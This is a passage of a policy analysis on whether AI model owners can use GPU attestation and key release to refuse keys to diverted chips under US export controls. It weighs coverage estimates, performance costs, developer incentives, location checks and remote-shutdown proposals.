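| Running a closed model on the customer's own hardware | The model's developer | Yes, if the developer requires attestation and checks certificate status |
| Running an open-weight model | Nobody | No |
| Training one's own model | Nobody else | No |
| Using a closed model through its maker's servers | Nobody, because the model runs on other GPUs | No |
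| Processing another party's protected data | The data owner | Yes, if the data owner requires attestation and checks certificate status |

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the holder of a diverted GPU can run one with confidential-computing mode off and never contact a verifier. The holder can also train models on it without a verifier, because the holder produces the weights and keeps any keys to them. Key release therefore does not serve one of the main aims of US export controls on AI chips, which is to limit the training of advanced models.

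When a customer uses a closed model through its maker's servers, the maker receives the customer's requests but no evidence about the customer's own hardware. The maker could close the account of a customer it suspected of holding diverted GPUs, but it would have to learn about the GPUs some other way. The customer could even use the model's answers to train another model on the diverted GPUs.

For the last and less familiar use in the table, *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) gives the example of a group of banks that want to look for fraud across all their customers without showing each other the records. Each bank can encrypt its data and release the key only to an attested machine. If that machine contains a revoked GPU, any of the banks could refuse to release its key.

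### An estimate of the reach

The estimate depends on how well open-weight models can replace closed ones. Delgado (2026) announced in *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* that up to eight of NVIDIA's DGX Spark desktop systems can together run "large, frontier-class models like Muse Spark Open". This is the seller's description of its hardware, not a test result. Still, the strongest open models are only some months behind the strongest closed ones, which is close enough for much ordinary work. According to NVIDIA, companies that must keep AI on their own premises often have to build their own models or use open ones, so many of them already do without closed models.

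Suppose there are *N* diverted GPUs. The number that key brokers refuse is then roughly

*N* × *s* × *v* × *k*

where *s* is the share of GPU time spent on work that needs someone else's key, *v* is the share of the GPUs that the manufacturer has revoked, and *k* is the share of keyholders that check and refuse. The table applies this to two groups of 1,000 GPUs. Nobody appears to have published figures for any of these shares, so all of the inputs are assumptions.

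| | Smuggled cluster | Businesses that bought unknowingly |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on open-weight models | 50% | 60% |
| Time spent training own models | 49% | 10% |
| Time spent on closed models | 1% | 25% |
| Time spent on others' protected data | 0% | 5% |
| Work that needs a key (*s*) | 1% | 30% |
| GPUs revoked (*v*) | 50% | 50% |
| Keyholders that refuse (*k*) | 50% | 50% |
| **GPUs refused, out of 1,000** | **2.5** | **75** |
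| **GPUs left idle after switching to open models** | **0.5** | **25** |

The closed-model share for the smuggled cluster is low because a smuggler would have trouble getting a licence from a closed model's developer. The last row assumes that holders can move 80 per cent of the refused closed-model work to an open model. They cannot do this with work that uses another party's protected data, because switching models does not give them the key to decrypt it.

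If nine in ten diverted GPUs are in smuggled clusters, brokers would refuse about 10 of every 1,000 diverted GPUs, and about 3 would end up idle. Even if NVIDIA revoked every diverted GPU and every keyholder refused them, brokers would block only 39 of every 1,000, because the others do work that needs no key.

The result depends most on how much closed-model work runs on customers' hardware. If the businesses spent 5 per cent of their GPU time on closed models instead of 25 per cent, brokers would refuse 25 of the 1,000 GPUs instead of 75. The actual share in 2026 is probably closer to 5 per cent than to 25.

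### Closed models on customers' hardware in 2026

Developers of closed models have only recently begun to offer them this way. Buck's *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* announced a preview of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, which lets customers run Google's services where they keep their data. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names SpaceXAI, which works with Dell, and Deepgram, a voice AI company that works with the security company Fortanix. Fortanix quotes an engineer at ElevenLabs, another voice company, who says organisations in government, healthcare and finance can run ElevenLabs' models on their own servers.

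Some other confidential deployments keep the model in a cloud. Cohere's Model Vault, which gives each customer a dedicated copy of a model, added confidential computing on 16 September, according to Kerner (2026) in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*. Google is also bringing Gemini to Cloud Dedicated, a service for European customers that need a sovereign cloud, according to Fraga (2026) in *Google prepara Gemini para ambientes de nuvem isolados e altamente seguros*.

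| Deployment | Where the model runs | Status | Attested key release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Customers' sites | In preview from April 2026 | Not described in the announcement |
| SpaceXAI with Dell | Customers' premises | Listed by NVIDIA as a customer story | Not described in the listing |
| Deepgram with Fortanix | Regulated customers' premises | Listed by NVIDIA as a customer story | Part of Fortanix's product |
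| ElevenLabs with Fortanix | Customers' own servers | Named by Fortanix as a user | Part of Fortanix's product |
| Cohere Model Vault | Dedicated cloud service | Launched in September 2026 | Attestation through Intel; key release not described |
| Gemini on Cloud Dedicated | European sovereign clouds | Announced in November 2026 | Not described in the announcement |

None of these companies seems to have published how many customers or GPUs are involved, or whether its broker checks the status of each GPU's certificate. Fortanix comes closest to describing enforcement, claiming that the "slightest deviation" from the verified attestation causes the encryption key to be revoked and the workload to be terminated. That should cover altered software, but a buyer should ask whether a change in certificate status also counts as a deviation.

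Attestation checks may soon cover GPUs in more places. On 21 October NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). It lets a developer run its own software on dedicated servers that belong to a cloud company or another business, without giving the servers' owner access to that software. Cohere plans to use it in Model Vault. CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale support NVIDIA's confidential computing. A developer that rents servers from many smaller cloud companies has a reason to check each GPU, because it didn't buy the hardware and may know little about the supplier.

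Demand for private deployment is growing too, but some of it will go to models that need no outside key. *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* (Haslam, 2026) describes air-gapped servers as vital to some large users. Kerner writes that NVIDIA, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton reportedly restricted their use of Anthropic's models after the company changed its data-retention policy. NVIDIA moved its sensitive work to its own models.

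NVIDIA's status list doesn't help with models that run on other companies' chips, some of which now also offer confidential computing. Google's first TPU with confidential computing, the TPU 8tx, pairs Google's accelerator with an AMD processor, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*.

### What confidential mode costs

Confidential-computing mode slows the hardware down. If the slowdown were large, customers would have a reason to prefer an open model with the mode off, and the checkpoint would no longer apply to those who switched.

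In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the performance loss from confidential computing on a server with an Intel processor and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each job with it on and off, using the same disks and GPUs.

| Job | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| One GPU, with well-configured and patched software | Under 1% |
| A 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
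| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| One GPU, with unmodified software in a poor configuration | About 35 to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |

Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from how the processor sends work to the GPU. Each instruction to start a computation takes about 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, where it has to travel through an encrypted channel. In a test program that sent about 181 of these instructions per step of text generation, each step took 2.4 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the whole sequence in advance so that the processor could start it with one instruction, each step took only 4 per cent longer.

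Using several GPUs adds further overhead because they have to encrypt what they send each other. This is why eight GPUs lose more performance than four, and why training, where the GPUs communicate constantly, loses the most. A developer can reduce the loss by using no more GPUs than the model needs.

NVIDIA reports that Blackwell reaches 98 per cent of normal inference performance in the best case, which is consistent with these results. Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai. They did not measure how long attestation takes, but a server attests only occasionally.

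For the hospital, a 3 per cent loss is like giving up a quarter of one of its eight GPUs, and a 35 per cent loss is like giving up nearly three. The developer builds the software image, so it decides which loss the hospital takes.

### The model owner's reasons to refuse

A developer's best reason to check for revocation is to protect its own model weights, not to enforce export controls. If NVIDIA revoked a certificate because someone had extracted the GPU's identity key, a developer that ignored the revocation would risk exposing those weights.

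A developer's interest in protecting its weights could also lead it to enforce revocations against diverted chips. NVIDIA can revoke a certificate without giving a reason, and a developer that can't tell whether a chip was revoked over a stolen key or a disputed sale will refuse it either way. If NVIDIA clearly labeled revocations for diversion, that would be fairer to the hospital, which could contest a mistake more easily. But it would probably weaken enforcement, because a developer that cared only about its weights could write a rule to ignore those revocations.

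The weights of the most dangerous models may never reach a contractor's premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe five security levels from the research organisation RAND. The top two are for models whose theft would be especially harmful, and at those levels RAND strongly recommends confidential computing with protection against physical attacks. According to elsiejang1, RAND judged in 2024 that GPUs lacked that protection. A developer that followed RAND would therefore use key release on customers' premises mainly for less dangerous models.

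Export law gives a developer another reason to refuse to release model keys to revoked GPUs. US regulations prohibit people from using, servicing or dealing in certain other ways with an item they know was exported illegally. "Knowledge" includes awareness that this is highly probable, and a regulator can infer it when someone deliberately avoids finding out. It is unclear whether releasing a model key would count as servicing a GPU. But a developer with a record in its logs that NVIDIA had revoked a GPU for diversion would find it hard to plead ignorance.

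A developer worried about this might choose not to check certificate status, so that its log contains nothing incriminating. The rule on deliberate avoidance makes that risky, but the risk depends on how actively the government pursues software companies in cases involving hardware that others own.

A contract can create a clearer duty by requiring the hospital to use lawfully obtained GPUs and stating that a revoked certificate suspends the service. The clause also helps in a dispute, because the hospital will have agreed to the suspension in advance. Pogorelec points out that once weights leave the developer's data centre, the developer has no technical way to enforce such terms without something like key release.

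### The model owner's reasons to look away

Refusing a key can cost the developer a customer. Let *M* be the profit it expects to lose by refusing, and let *F* be the loss it would suffer if releasing the key led to a penalty or a theft, which happens with probability *p*. On purely financial grounds, the developer should refuse when

*p* × *F* > *M*

Suppose the hospital's licence brings in $2 million of profit a year and *F* is $10 million. If the contractor can replace the GPU in two weeks and the developer refunds the hospital for that time, *M* is about $77,000, so refusing makes sense if *p* is above 0.8 per cent. If the hospital would cancel and the developer would lose a year's profit, refusing makes sense only if *p* is above 20 per cent.

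Developers will find it easier to refuse one bad GPU than a whole diverted cluster, because a buyer with one bad GPU can fix the problem and stay a customer, while the holder of the cluster would have to replace everything. Unfortunately, the cluster matters more for export enforcement.

A developer that checks chip status will also lose customers with doubtful hardware to any competitor that offers a similar model without checking. It may lose some honest customers too, if they fear being cut off by mistake. Streaming services faced a similar choice about whether to serve old phones, and some did. A shared default setting or a legal duty would reduce this pressure because every developer would refuse revoked chips at the same time.

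Wrong refusals are another worry, because the hospital's contract is with the developer, not NVIDIA. The developer could limit its liability for refusals based on a manufacturer's revocation, and a careful hospital would ask for something in return, such as a temporary exception while NVIDIA checks its records.

Finally, the developer would depend on a competitor, because NVIDIA publishes its own open models, including Nemotron 4 Super. If NVIDIA revoked the hospital's GPU, the developer's closed model would stop at the next check, while an open NVIDIA model would keep running on the same GPU. There is no evidence that NVIDIA would revoke certificates to win customers, and doing so would damage trust in its hardware.

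### When the data owner holds the key

The data owner can run the same kind of checkpoint for its records. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the owner should also be able to confirm that the machine is running the expected AI system and not a program that copies the data.

Some recent products give data owners the necessary evidence. Cohere says that every response from Model Vault's confidential service comes with an attestation report that the customer can use to verify the hardware and software. Kerner notes that it isn't clear whether the verification happens for every request or only when the machine starts. If it happens only at startup, a later revocation would not show up in the report.

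The two kinds of key can also be used together. *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in a way that protected both the model's weights and a confidential benchmark. When each side holds its own key, a diverted GPU can run the work only if both sides release their keys.

Data owners probably have even less reason than developers to act on a disputed sale. A hospital that runs its own system wants its patients' records to stay private, and a diverted GPU keeps them as private as any other. Refusing to release the records would shut down that system. But a drug company that sends trial data to an outside contractor for analysis can refuse more easily, because it can go to another contractor, and it may not want its name connected with smuggled hardware.

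Open-weight models make the data owner's key more important. If the drug company's data is valuable and the analysis runs on an open model, the company is the only party with a key to withhold. But withholding it can block a revoked chip only when the data belongs to someone other than the GPU's holder. In the worked example, that was true of 5 per cent of the businesses' work and none of the smugglers'.

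### Key release, location checks and remote shutdown

Proposals to use hardware to help enforce export controls involve different mechanisms, and many of the objections apply to only one of them.

| Mechanism | What it does | What the holder of a diverted GPU loses |
|---|---|---|
| Key release | A keyholder checks the GPU before handing over a key | The model or data that needs the key |
| Location check | The GPU or its server provides evidence of where it is | Nothing, until someone acts on the evidence |
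| Remote shutdown | The GPU stops or slows down without permission to run | All use of the GPU |

In the blog post, elsiejang1 argues that the packages of chips, models and software that the US government wants companies to export to allies should include GPU confidential computing. The aim is to protect American model weights in foreign data centres, where a government might press local employees to help steal them. elsiejang1 does not propose refusing keys to diverted chips. NVIDIA similarly promotes key release as a way for developers to sell closed models without giving up control of them. It does not appear to have taken a public position on using revocation and key release against diverted GPUs.

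Alpay and Alpay cite proposals that controlled chips should be able to prove they run only in approved countries. They tested a version that times messages between a GPU's server and computers in known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds through optical fibre means the server is at most about 79 kilometres away. With 169 measuring points, they placed a rented B200 within 44 kilometres of its stated data centre and rejected all 11 false locations they tried.

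A location check based on network delay can show that a server is near an approved site, but it can't prove that a server is in a forbidden country, because a dishonest operator can add delay to make the server seem farther away. An operator could also relay the test to a GPU in an approved country, unless the check identifies the GPU that answers. Location evidence would mostly help NVIDIA or a government decide which certificates to revoke, and someone would still have to refuse to release keys to the revoked chips.

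In 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discussed a stronger mechanism, in which a chip would stop working unless its licence was periodically renewed. This would cover training and open-weight models, which key release cannot. But it would require changes to the chip itself, and a mistake would have far worse consequences.

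NVIDIA objects strongly to remote shutdown. In August 2025 it published a statement that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors, arguing that hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. It has been more open to location checks that the customer chooses to run. In December 2025 it described optional software that data-centre operators could use to monitor their GPUs, including their location, though a smuggler would not install it.

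NVIDIA's objection to a kill switch applies only partly to key release, because refusing to release a key leaves the GPU working. But someone who stole the responder's signing key could sign false "good" answers and also false "revoked" ones, which would stop closed models from running at every site whose broker follows the responder. That attack would become more useful as more developers relied on the check.

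Other researchers doubt that confidential computing is strong enough for governance. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point to practical attacks on it and to the physical attacks that NVIDIA does not promise to stop. They suggest giving a GPU timed puzzles, so that slow answers show it is busy with other work. This measures how much somebody is using a GPU and needs no trusted hardware, but they present it as a source of clues, not a way to enforce rules.

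### What US rules require

No US rule in force appears to require a model owner to check a GPU's certificate before releasing a key. The general export rules on knowledge could make the owner liable in some circumstances, but they do not specifically require this check.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for controlled chips before export. As introduced, it would also require licensed exporters to report chips found somewhere they shouldn't be. These duties would fall on chip exporters, not on a model owner that only licenses software. The bill could still affect key release by giving NVIDIA more evidence for revoking certificates.

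Executive Order 14320, which set up the US programme for exporting complete AI systems, calls for measures to protect the security of the models. According to elsiejang1, the programme lacks specific guidance on hardware-level measures. If the US government wanted model owners to enforce chip revocation, it could add that requirement to the programme, at least for the exports the programme supports.

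### Whether the owner enforces or only applies NVIDIA's decision

If the developer disagrees with NVIDIA, it can allow a revoked GPU or block one that NVIDIA has not revoked, but only for its own models. The table compares the developer's power with the manufacturer's and the verifier's.

| | Manufacturer | Verifier | Model owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can cause the refusal of a legitimate GPU | At every broker that checks status | For customers who use the verifier | For its own models |
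| Can let a diverted GPU through | By not revoking it, or by reversing a revocation | By omitting the status from its result | By ignoring the status |
| Knows about the sale | From its sales records | Usually nothing | What the customer says |
| Can stop other uses of the GPU | No | No | No |

The developer therefore has the final say over its own model, but most developers will have neither the information nor the staff to investigate a sale. They will install a broker, accept its defaults and rely on the verifier's overall result. Even a verifier run by another company gets certificate status from NVIDIA. A developer could start refusing diverted GPUs without having decided to, because NVIDIA's service reports a revoked certificate as a failure.

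"Enforcer" is too strong a word for most developers, who would be applying NVIDIA's decision as a shop applies a bank's decision when it declines a cancelled card. The shop can hand over the goods anyway, but it takes the loss if the bank was right. A developer becomes an enforcer when it keeps its own list, investigates cases and is prepared to reject chips that NVIDIA accepts or accept chips that NVIDIA has revoked. Only developers with very valuable models and few customers are likely to do that.

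Whoever controls NVIDIA's status list would then hold much of the power over closed models on customers' hardware. A government able to order or persuade NVIDIA to revoke certificates would share that power. It would not need to approach each developer, because brokers that follow the default would refuse the GPUs automatically. Supporters of export controls may see this as an advantage, but a hospital in a country that has fallen out with the United States could lose a model over a dispute that involved neither the hospital nor the developer.

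Developers can keep some of that power by reserving the right to make exceptions, and customers can ask for this in their contracts. It would help more if NVIDIA published its grounds for revoking a GPU, told the holder which ground applied and let an independent body hear appeals. Developers would then have a better reason to accept NVIDIA's decisions, and the hospital could take its complaint to that body instead of to a developer that knows nothing about the sale.
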